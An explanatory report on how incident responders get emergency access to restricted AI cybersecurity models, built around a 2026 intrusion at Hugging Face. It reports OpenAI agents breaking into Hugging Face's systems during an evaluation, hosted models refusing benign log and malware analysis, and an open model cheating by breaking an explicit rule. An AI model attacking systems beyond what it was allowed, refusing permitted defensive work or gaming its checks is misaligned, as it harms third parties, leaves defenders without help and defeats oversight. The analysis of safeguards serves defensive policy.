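# Emergency access to restricted AI cyber capabilities for incident responders

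## What do responders need from a restricted AI model during an attack?

Emergency access to restricted AI cyber capabilities means letting a defender who is under attack use a powerful AI model, or a less restricted form of one, before the developer has finished its usual checks. A model that can find a flaw in a program and show how to exploit it helps an attacker as much as the person repairing the program. Leading developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, therefore limit their models' strongest cybersecurity capabilities to users they have vetted, an arrangement known as gated access. Vetting takes time that a defender in the middle of an attack may not have. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, faced this problem in July 2026, when commercial models blocked its staff's attempts to analyse an intrusion. Drug regulators have long faced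 a similar choice over patients who cannot wait for a medicine to finish its trials, and their exceptions offer a precedent.

Incident responders are people or firms that investigate and contain a cyberattack and repair the damage, for their own organisation or for a client. What they need from a model depends on what they are doing at the time.

### The course of an incident

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on incident response. Responders detect and analyze an attack, contain it, eradicate it and recover, though in practice these phases overlap.

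Detection starts with records of logins, network connections and program launches. Nearly all of this activity is harmless, and there are far too many records for people to read, so software filters them and analysts decide whether what remains is an incident. The signs often become clearer later in an attack, when the damage is also greater. A language model can do some of the sorting. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's detection system used one to separate real signals from daily noise, and correlating those signals exposed the intrusion.

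In the analysis phase, responders work out how the attacker got in and what they did, in what order and on which machines. They study attack artefacts, which are things the attacker leaves behind, such as commands, malicious code and traffic to a control server (the machine from which the attacker directs the operation). Hugging Face staff ran AI agents over their entire log of more than 17,000 attacker actions to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, extract technical traces to search for elsewhere, and tell real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this took hours, whereas such work would usually take days.

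Containment stops an attack from spreading, for example by isolating a machine, disabling an account or blocking an address. It depends on thorough analysis, because a superficial search can miss machines the intruder is still using. A model can help by drafting blocking rules and searching other systems for the same traces. Some teams delay containment and steer the intruder into a decoy environment to gather evidence, but Nelson and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous, since the intruder may use the delay to gain more access or reach other systems.

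During eradication, responders remove malware and breached accounts and fix every flaw the attacker exploited. A model can help write and test a patch. During recovery, responders restore clean backups, rebuild machines and change passwords. They should fix the root cause before putting the restored systems back into use. A model can review configurations and draft the final report. Recovery often takes weeks or months.

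How much AI helps with this work is still uncertain. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, lists triage, automated response and report writing among the uses, but finds the strongest results in controlled or pilot settings. Hugging Face's account is one company's description of one incident, but unlike most of the evidence, it describes a real attack at full scale.

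### How developers restrict cyber use

Developers restrict cyber use in layers, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the main ones. OpenAI trains the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. Automated monitors look for signs of suspicious cyber activity. Users who want to do higher-risk work must verify their identity.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the automated filters, called safety classifiers, as smaller AI systems that run alongside the main model and block requests or answers that look potentially harmful. Classifiers can miss harmful requests or block harmless ones, so Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this overblocking a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more harmless ones. For Claude Fable 5,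 which it released to the public in June 2026, Anthropic made the margin much wider than for any earlier model and sent blocked requests to a weaker model.

At the launch, Anthropic reported that these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom presumably never mention malware, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards trigger for responders. Security specialists had more trouble with them. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, as saying, "It rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related."

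In principle, the filters should rarely interrupt responders. Anthropic's later account of the Fable 5 classifiers sorts cyber requests into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use (useful to both attackers and defenders), low-risk dual use, and benign. Incident response, log analysis and malware reverse engineering (taking malicious code apart to see how it works) are all classed as benign, so a block on this work is probably a false positive rather than the result of a rule against it. Yet *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for Anthropic's vetting scheme, lists incident response and malware analysis as work that vetted users can do with fewer interruptions, and warns that even approved work may still be blocked.

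Restrictions can also be tighter for particular users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A responder who pastes in hundreds of attack commands in one night could plausibly be flagged.

Gated access instead changes the safeguards for a given user, and need not involve another model. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a small group of defenders in June 2026, was the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. This is useful to a responder who needs help immediately, because a model with the capability is already running and the developer only has to decide who gets access.

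### The same request from either side

A responder might find a strange command on a company server. Most of it is a long run of letters and digits in Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as plain text ("hello" becomes "aGVsbG8="). Attackers often encode instructions this way so that simple filters and hurried readers miss them. The responder can give the command to the model and ask it to decode the text, explain each step and say how the program survives a restart. The answer will show which address to block and which start-up entry to delete.

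An attacker could send the same request with the same script, either to learn what somebody else's malicious script does before reusing it or to check that a disguised version of their own still makes sense. A filter that works only from the text cannot tell an attacker from a responder in these cases.

Adding "I am a responder and this is my server" does not help, because anyone can type that. In older models, it seems to have made refusals more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to three language models during a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said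 they had authorization, compared with 11.6% of the others.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks, since students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when making sensitive requests. A second test partly addresses this problem. When the researchers reworded the requests to remove the claim of authorization but kept the tasks the same, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers often make false ones. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The models refused none of the log-analysis requests, however, which is still relevant to current practice. Hugging Face's blocked work was also log analysis, but its log was full of real attack commands, which the company had to submit in bulk.

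Campbell and colleagues want models to judge intent better, partly by considering more of the conversation. This would probably reduce needless refusals, but it would not establish who is asking, because a patient attacker can write a convincing conversation and supply real logs stolen from a victim. Anthropic distinguishes legitimate from harmful high-risk work by asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?", and both answers have to come from outside the chat.

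### Three levels of need

The requests a responder might make vary in danger and can usefully be divided into three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) comes close to illustrating these levels by comparing the company's answers to users with different degrees of access.

**Level 1 is reading and explaining attack artefacts.** The model decodes scripts, interprets logs and describes what a piece of malware does. This makes up most of the defender's analysis phase, and containment depends on it. An impostor gains comparatively little, because the model explains material they already have and gives them no new means of breaking in. This work falls in the benign class, which Anthropic describes as having little to no chance of abuse. That description slightly understates the risk. A malware author could ask which features of a program give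 it away and then change them. A thief with a stolen log could ask which credentials appear in it, which is what Hugging Face's responders needed to know about their own logs.

At Level 2, the responder builds an isolated copy of the affected system and has the model write a proof of concept, a small program that triggers the suspected flaw. If the program works, the attacker could have used that flaw to get in. If it stops working after the patch, the patch blocks that method. Without this test, a team may rebuild its servers and leave the original flaw in place.

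OpenAI's demonstration used a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit and offered safer aids, such as a version scanner and rules for searching logs. For a vetted user, the same model produced a deliberately vulnerable test server, a working exploit and instructions. The public version of GPT-6 Astra has a similar limit. It reviews and patches code but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

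At this level, an impostor gains an exploit that works on the test copy and will generally work on any unpatched system of the same kind, whoever owns it. How much that matters depends on the flaw. When Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to produce one exploit demonstration in June 2026, Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same one. An impostor who obtained that exploit through an emergency scheme would have gained almost nothing. The gain would be greater with a working exploit for a difficult, little-known flaw that has no patch.

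At **level 3**, the model acts on live systems, usually as an agent that can run commands. Some of this work is ordinary administration, such as isolating a computer, revoking passwords or deploying a patch. Responders can do these things with their existing tools, but the model can do them faster across hundreds of machines. Other work takes the form of an attack, such as running the exploit against a live server to check whether it is still vulnerable. In OpenAI's example, a vetted user asked GPT-5.5 to run a harmless command through the exploit on a live target, but it declined. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group, wrote a program to identify likely weak points on the target, try the exploit and collect the results. It also tested the program on a local practice server.

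This kind of access gives an impostor both a tool and an agent that can use it to complete an attack on someone else's network. Even the administrative functions are risky, because an intruder with stolen administrator passwords could ask the agent to disable accounts and isolate machines, locking the victim out of its own systems.

The form of access matters at every level. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the risk as greatest when a user has direct access to the model and can try to steer it, and much lower when the user receives only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert. A responder at Level 1 could often manage with a finished report on the artefacts. A report seems less likely to be enough at Level 3, where the responder has to react to the result of each command.

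### Minutes, identity and third parties

Time is the most obvious difficulty. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, an average of two or three a minute. Most of these actions failed, but an attacker who can immediately try again does not need many successes, and the failures add to the evidence that responders must read.

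Responders need some levels of help sooner than others, though. Reading artefacts is urgent almost from the first minute, because responders don't know what to shut off until they have done it. Reproducing the flaw can often wait some hours, unless the attacker keeps using it to get back in. The most urgent live actions, such as disconnecting a machine, seldom need a restricted model. If this is right, the help responders need soonest would also be the least useful to an impostor.

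A requester's identity is hardest to verify during an attack, which is when requests for emergency access arrive. A developer can normally check a company email address or login, but an intruder may control both and could send messages posing as the victim's security chief. A legitimate responder may also not work for the victim. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that organisations contract out part of their defence and that smaller ones cannot afford large teams or the most talented defenders. The person asking for access may work for a firm that the victim hired an hour ago, and may have little evidence of the arrangement beyond a phone call.

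If the developer wrongly refuses a responder, the victim and its customers suffer, but the victim knows that it asked and can look for help elsewhere. If the developer wrongly gives an attacker access, the harm falls mostly on the owners of the systems the attacker then breaks into, who took no part in the decision and may never learn of it. An impostor who is refused also loses little by trying again under another name. A developer that grants every urgent request therefore puts those owners at risk, but one that waits until it is certain will usually answer after the attacker has finished.

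## What happened when Hugging Face's responders were blocked?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking ability. Hugging Face's responders learned this only a week after shutting the intruder out, and until then they were dealing with an unknown AI agent. The commercial models they tried first refused much of the analysis, so they finished it with a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

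### Detection over a weekend

The roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later recovered run from the small hours of Thursday, July 9, to the afternoon of Monday, July 13. These times come from the company's summary, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The early actions include preparations on other companies' systems. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, dates the break-in itself to Saturday, July 11. That was also the busiest day, with 44% of the recovered actions, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

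Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected the intruder, but according to noze, the alerts did not get enough priority and nobody connected them while the attack was running. The AI triage that Hugging Face credits with exposing the compromise must therefore have connected them late. The team cut the intruder's network access on the Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Any developer that offers emergency access would also need to respond quickly on any day, since about two thirds of the recovered actions fell on the Saturday and Sunday.

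### Which requests failed

While stopping the intrusion, the responders retrieved some of the agent's logs from an outside machine it had been using as a base. They matched these logs against their own platform's records, which gave them a very long list of commands, many of them unreadable. They needed to know what each command had done.

Hugging Face's responders first tried leading models hosted on the developers' own servers. The company's July 16 disclosure did not name the models, but its July 27 technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The report says they "refused a large part of that work", as quoted in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the blocked tasks as malware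 analysis and incident-response analysis. According to noze's summary of the report, the safeguards did not distinguish between taking an exploit apart and launching one. Anthropic classes such defensive analysis as benign, so the refusals were presumably mistakes.

"A large part" implies that some requests got through, but partial answers are of limited use in this work. If the model skips a tenth of the commands, the responder cannot tell whether one of them stole another password. Repeated refusals can also cause further trouble, and Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, complained that a responder risks having their account flagged in the middle of an incident.

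### The switch to GLM-5.2

The team moved the analysis to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released about a month earlier. They ran a quantised version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own infrastructure, no outside filter examined the requests.

The intruder had split up and scrambled much of its traffic. GLM-5.2 helped the team undo this, decode most of the hidden material and build an interface for examining the agent's actions. According to noze, once the team had reproduced the intruder's key, it found four times as many secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, as a simple search of the logs had. Responders can revoke only the credentials they know about, so a team that had stopped at the readable text could have left an intruder with working credentials.

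Hugging Face noted a second benefit of running the model locally. The live credentials and the attacker's code in the logs never left the company's systems.

### Attribution, and access that came too late

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI asked the same day whether it had been among the victims, according to a timeline compiled from an OpenAI conference talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help revoke some Hugging Face credentials that had come up in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

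On July 21, eight days after the intruder's last recorded action, OpenAI (2026) published the attribution and announced in the same post that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme for vetted defenders. By OpenAI's account, Hugging Face had already begun containment and was reconstructing the attack with open models when the two teams first made contact. The access could help the company strengthen its defences afterwards, but played no part in the initial response.

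It would not have solved the original problem either, because it was Anthropic's models that had refused. Hugging Face's case was also unusual, since it joined as a victim of OpenAI's models and a partner in OpenAI's investigation. A company attacked by an ordinary criminal group would not have the same reason to expect a developer's attention.

### What the refusals cost

There appears to be no public figure for how much time Hugging Face lost, but the dates give a rough limit. The responders obtained the agent's logs while stopping the attack, which ended on July 13, and they described their analysis on July 16. The failed attempt, the switch to another model and the analysis must all have happened within about three days, unless the team had tried the hosted models earlier on a smaller set of logs.

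If this reading is right, much of the blocked work came around or after the time the intruder lost access, so the refusals probably did little to prolong the intrusion. They could still have done damage, because stolen credentials remain useful until someone revokes them, and at that point Hugging Face did not know who held them.

Hugging Face's best-known figure, that AI did in hours what usually takes days, compares analysis by AI with analysis by people. It doesn't compare GLM-5.2 with the models that refused, so it can't show how much the refusals hurt the company's response. It does suggest that the same refusals would have delayed a team with no substitute model by days, because that team would have had to read the logs by hand.

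Nearly all the work was also at Level 1, the least dangerous level. Hugging Face describes closing the flaws and rebuilding the affected machines without mentioning any need for a model that could write a working exploit or act on live systems. So the case is good evidence that responders need quick access to analysis, but not that they need the stronger capabilities just as quickly. It also doesn't show how a developer would handle an urgent appeal, because automated filters blocked the requests and no request to Anthropic for an exception appears in the accounts of the incident.

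### The argument over safeguards

The disclosure drew quick reactions, several before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose models were responsible. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported that Sacks saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without difficulty.

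This is hard to dispute for log analysis. An attacker who wants a script explained can download GLM-5.2 too, so a refusal by Claude protects almost nobody. The argument is much weaker for finding and exploiting new flaws, where the best American models are ahead and restricting them does keep something from attackers. Sacks also left out the administration's pressure on developers, which gives them good reason to block too much. In June the administration had used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had got around Fable's cyber safeguards. It had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its own safeguards.

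Delangue went further and called the leading closed models dangerous to rely on during an attack. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Delangue told Fortune, adding that attackers already use AI agents and respect no guardrails. Delangue is not neutral, having long opposed restrictions on open models, from which the company makes its money. The practical complaint is still valid, because responders can't base a plan on a tool that may refuse at any moment. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, also in The Batch, similarly blamed "excessive guardrails" for hindering the defence.

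Hugging Face's official position was milder than its chief executive's. The company wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. That position is compatible with making the filters more accurate or allowing exceptions to them.

The July 21 attribution also changed what the case implies about attackers. Hugging Face had complained that guardrails held up its own work while no usage policy bound the attacker. That was true, but only because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals and left out its usual classifiers to measure their full ability. Nobody had tricked a public model into attacking. The incident therefore does not support the claim that safeguards stop only defenders and, if anything, shows what such models can do without safeguards.

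The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes a more general case for safeguards. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, improve its filters, ban users and withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of these things, and users can often train away the model's refusals. The main reason to prefer an exception on a hosted model to a general move towards open models is that the developer can monitor the exception and end it.

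### A local model prepared in advance

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. Four days after the disclosure, Boudier (2026) published a practical guide for companies, *Be Ready Before the Attack*. If every defender had such a model ready, few would need an emergency exception just to read their logs.

A downloaded model keeps sensitive data in house. For a victim whose logs are full of customer records, that may matter more than avoiding refusals. The model also stays available whatever its developer or a government decides. The June export controls on Anthropic's models showed that access to a hosted model can be lost. Refusals are rare but do happen. In AISI's tests, another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but answered after a few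 repeat attempts.

Responders who turn to an open model get a less capable one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, compared open and closed models. On 70 short tasks, including reverse engineering and cryptography, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

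Later tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fit the same pattern, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, performs at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

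AI cyber capabilities can advance considerably in several months. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described two OpenAI models that, with their safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the July intrusion, had failed every time.

However, these tests mostly measure attacking, and a responder may not need a model as strong as the attacker's, because explaining an existing command is generally easier than inventing one. In July, GLM-5.2 deciphered most of what the intruders had left behind, even though they were GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable prototype. The gap in capability probably matters more when a responder has to find an unknown flaw or test a patch for it.

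Reliability is a separate worry. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of the tasks and completed three, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. But *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model also repeatedly broke an explicit rule against reproducing code from memory. Irregular advises organisations to check how well such a model follows restrictions before giving it more autonomy. A responder can check the model's explanations of logs against the logs themselves, but letting it act on live systems means relying on it to obey instructions such as "do not touch the backup server".

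Running the models is fairly cheap. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model, at the developers' advertised prices. But a defender who wants to keep the data in house has to own or reserve suitable hardware, which may sit idle for years, and needs staff who can install the model, connect it to the company's logs and keep it up to date. Hugging Face runs AI models for a living and had the hardware and the staff. In a comment under its disclosure, one reader asked whether teams without an expensive eight-processor server were "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs well enough on four Sparks, Nvidia's small desktop computers for AI work. Even if that is right, someone has to buy the machines and test the setup before an incident.

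Incident response firms could spread the cost by keeping one model ready for all their clients. A client's logs would then have to leave its systems, unless the firm brought the hardware to the client. A victim that has neither prepared a model nor hired such a firm will still turn to a hosted model first, as Hugging Face did.

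## How fast can a defender get access today?

A responder repeatedly blocked by a hosted model's filters can apply to its developer for vetted access. Anthropic aims to answer applicants for its lowest tier within two days, while OpenAI publishes no target. By comparison, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to get from the first machine they compromised to another on the same network.

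### From chosen partners to open applications

OpenAI started with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. At that stage, OpenAI offered more permissive models only through a separate programme that required an invitation.

In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. *Project Glasswing* mentions more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants were to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June. The project was meant to prevent attacks, and a company that had just found an intruder in its network had no obvious way to join that night.

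OpenAI opened its programme to more people sooner, setting out in April to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that verification should become more automatic over time. OpenAI still limited its most permissive models to a smaller, vetted group.

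OpenAI and Anthropic now take applications for every tier. In August OpenAI reorganised its programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program used to offer a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. Since October it has had three tiers, all of which include the newer Mythos models.

### What each tier covers

The table compares the tiers as Anthropic and OpenAI describe them. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

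| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Penetration testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |
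| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, patch validation | Organisations and individuals | None published | None published |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Organisations | None published | None published |

Both companies put incident response in their lowest tier, where vetting is lightest. This suits responders, since the help they need soonest is usually at Level 1, reading and explaining attack artefacts. It is less clear whether the lowest tier covers Level 2. Anthropic's Defense Access covers "vulnerability triage and validation", which may include a small proof of concept, but the company reserves exploit development for Red Team Access. Anyone who wants to run an exploit against a live server, at Level 3, will probably need a higher tier.

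### Applying to Anthropic

The two-day target is recent; earlier in the autumn, Anthropic aimed to reply to all applicants within seven business days. Under both targets, the reply may be a request for more information, so an applicant can hear back on time and still have no access. Anthropic tells applicants whose review runs past the target that they don't need to contact support.

A responder could probably gather the paperwork for Defense Access in an hour. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number and describes its security work. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

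A mistake in the application can delay access. Only an owner or administrator of the account can apply for an organisation, and nobody can edit or cancel an application after sending it. Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its Claude Console account, which developers use to connect their own software, as separate organisations, so approval for one doesn't carry over to the other. A responder who applied from the Claude account could therefore be approved and still find the company's log-analysis tool subject to the ordinary safeguards. Rejected applicants have to wait seven days before applying again.

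Applicants must also attest to certain security controls. For Defense Access, these are multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and replacing API keys, the codes that let programs use the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, the authentication must resist phishing, as a hardware security key does, and long-lived API keys will no longer qualify. Many companies could meet the current rules in an evening, but the new ones will be harder to meet quickly, especially for a company whose login system an intruder controls.

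A defender who applies for Red Team Access during an attack will not get it in time. It requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls, restrictions on outgoing network traffic and proof of expertise. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation, for example, needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates and evidence of recent work. Reviews are already taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Anthropic gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest, so a team that asks for Red Team Access can have Defense Access in the meantime.

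For Specialized Access, the top tier, Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth together with the US government. Few responders should need this tier. Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and that running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access.

### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how organisations get access. An administrator submits a form, and the identity-checking company Persona emails the organisation's contact to verify the business. OpenAI then runs its own checks, decides which tier the organisation may have, sets up access and sends a welcome email. OpenAI has good reason not to rush this step, because an intruder may be reading the organisation's email.

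OpenAI doesn't say how long getting access takes. It tells applicants that verification may be quick but that the final timing "depends on the broader review and provisioning process". Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification, and paying customers aren't guaranteed approval.

Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue. Before they can begin identity verification, they need a paid plan, OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting turned on, and a physical security key. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count, so a responder without a suitable key has to buy one first, which could take longer than the attack. The security setting isn't available for employer-managed accounts, so an employee whose company hasn't applied can't get individual access with their work login.

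Approval may also cover less than a responder expects. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and several older models. OpenAI's stronger GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users unless their organisation also has Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards unless the request itself runs under Red. OpenAI says it is working to extend Blue to Astra. Until then, a responder with only Blue approval has to choose between Astra, which is more capable but may refuse, and a weaker model that is less likely to refuse.

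Blue removes the filters around the models it covers, but not the refusals that OpenAI trained into them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing authentication or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only under Red, completed 95.0%.

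These are mostly attack tasks, so the figures are weak evidence of how well Blue works for reading logs, and OpenAI gives no comparable figure for incident response. But a responder can't rely on Blue for difficult work at Level 2, though simpler work may be possible. In its onboarding guide, OpenAI suggests testing new access by asking for a proof of concept for the React flaw from its earlier demonstration, but it doesn't promise that the model will comply.

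### Between approval and the first request

On most of Anthropic's individual and small-team plans, access starts automatically after approval. Larger customers have to switch it on. An Enterprise owner assigns the programme to a role, while a Console administrator chooses a non-default workspace, adds the users and makes the workspace meet the tier's security rules.

OpenAI's controls are also off by default. After an administrator enables them, the change can take 10 to 15 minutes to reach users. People who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through ChatGPT then have to turn on their own setting, and a responder who misses it will keep getting ordinary refusals.

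None of this takes long if the right administrator is awake and can log in. During an attack, that person may be locked out or may have disabled their own account as a precaution. OpenAI imposes a 48-hour wait on individuals recovering an account that uses Advanced Account Security if they have lost their usual ways of signing in. The delay keeps thieves out, but it also holds up responders who are locked out.

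Companies that use Claude through a cloud provider wait longest. Their access to Mythos starts about five business days after approval, and those with a committed contract must also complete a form and accept an offer in the provider's marketplace. Access to Opus and Sonnet with reduced safeguards starts sooner on some of these services. But on Amazon Bedrock, the programme is open only to organisations exempt from data retention, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of safety alerts that Anthropic normally requires.

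User limits can also cause trouble for a company that calls in extra people during an attack. Defense Access has no user limit by default. Under Red Team Access, a company can add only members of the team it named in its application, and every administrator counts toward the limit of 75 users. If a Console customer exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone.

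Data retention can hold up a response even when the technical setup is finished. Anthropic keeps data from everyone in the programme to monitor for misuse, except for organisations that already have an exemption. It is preparing an alternative that would let eligible organisations store the data on cloud systems they control. Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak does not include zero data retention, so a customer that wants OpenAI to keep no data has to request this separately before its team starts work.

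For routine security work this is a reasonable trade-off. But the victim of an attack may need its lawyers' approval before it sends another company logs that contain passwords and customer records. Any organisation that plans to use a hosted model would do better to settle the question before an attack.

### Firms that respond for clients

Outside firms that handle attacks for clients face the most obstacles. Anthropic's ordinary approval covers only a company's own code, products and systems. To work for clients, a firm needs one approval for itself and another for the service it offers. The second takes about a week, and the firm can't apply for it until it has the first. A firm starting from nothing can therefore expect to wait around nine days, even if Anthropic meets its target times for both approvals. If the firm uses its access for a client before it has both, Anthropic can remove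 it from the programme.

The firm's own staff must also operate the model and review the results. The client may not prompt the model or see its raw output, and may receive only finished work, such as a report or a patch. These conditions keep the capability with people Anthropic has vetted, but they suit a planned security review better than an emergency, in which the firm's analysts and the client's engineers may be looking at the same screen. Read strictly, they would bar the engineers from seeing the model's answers until the firm's staff had checked them.

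Anthropic approves the service rather than each client. A response firm approved last month can apparently take on a new victim tonight without applying again. The week's delay therefore affects firms that have not yet been approved and the victims who hire them.

OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak customers from using their access for security services they sell to others. Firms that serve clients have to join a separate partner programme, described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and their permitted client work includes incident response. Access stays with the partner and does not pass to the client, much as under Anthropic's rules. OpenAI does not say how long it takes to approve a new partner.

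For a victim without access, the quickest option today may be to hire someone who already has it. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* mentions more than 35 products and services from partners that use its models. Anthropic is also building Mythos into its partners' security tools. But the victim has to find a partner with available staff and agree terms during an attack, and smaller organisations may not be able to pay.

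### Asking for an exception

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes an emergency route. As of December 2, 2026, Anthropic's page on the programme lists no faster review for applicants under attack, no temporary access and no telephone number. OpenAI's guides to Daybreak list none of these. Other developers may have their own arrangements.

OpenAI lets approved customers report a clearly defensive request that its systems have blocked. They send support the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task. OpenAI doesn't promise a reply time, and this route is of little use to a victim it hasn't approved. An approved customer whose access is set up wrongly can mention "timing constraints" when asking for a correction.

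A developer may be able to act quickly even without a published route. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme about a day after the two companies realised they were investigating the same intrusion, though it may have started the process earlier. Few victims would get that kind of attention. But the case suggests that slow vetting is partly a matter of priority, and that a developer could answer some victims much faster if it had staff ready.

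### The attacker's clock

Security companies often measure an attacker's speed by breakout time, the interval between compromising a first machine and moving to a second. Defenders want to contain an intruder within that time, because afterwards they have more than one machine to clean. The average breakout time CrowdStrike measured fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, when the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

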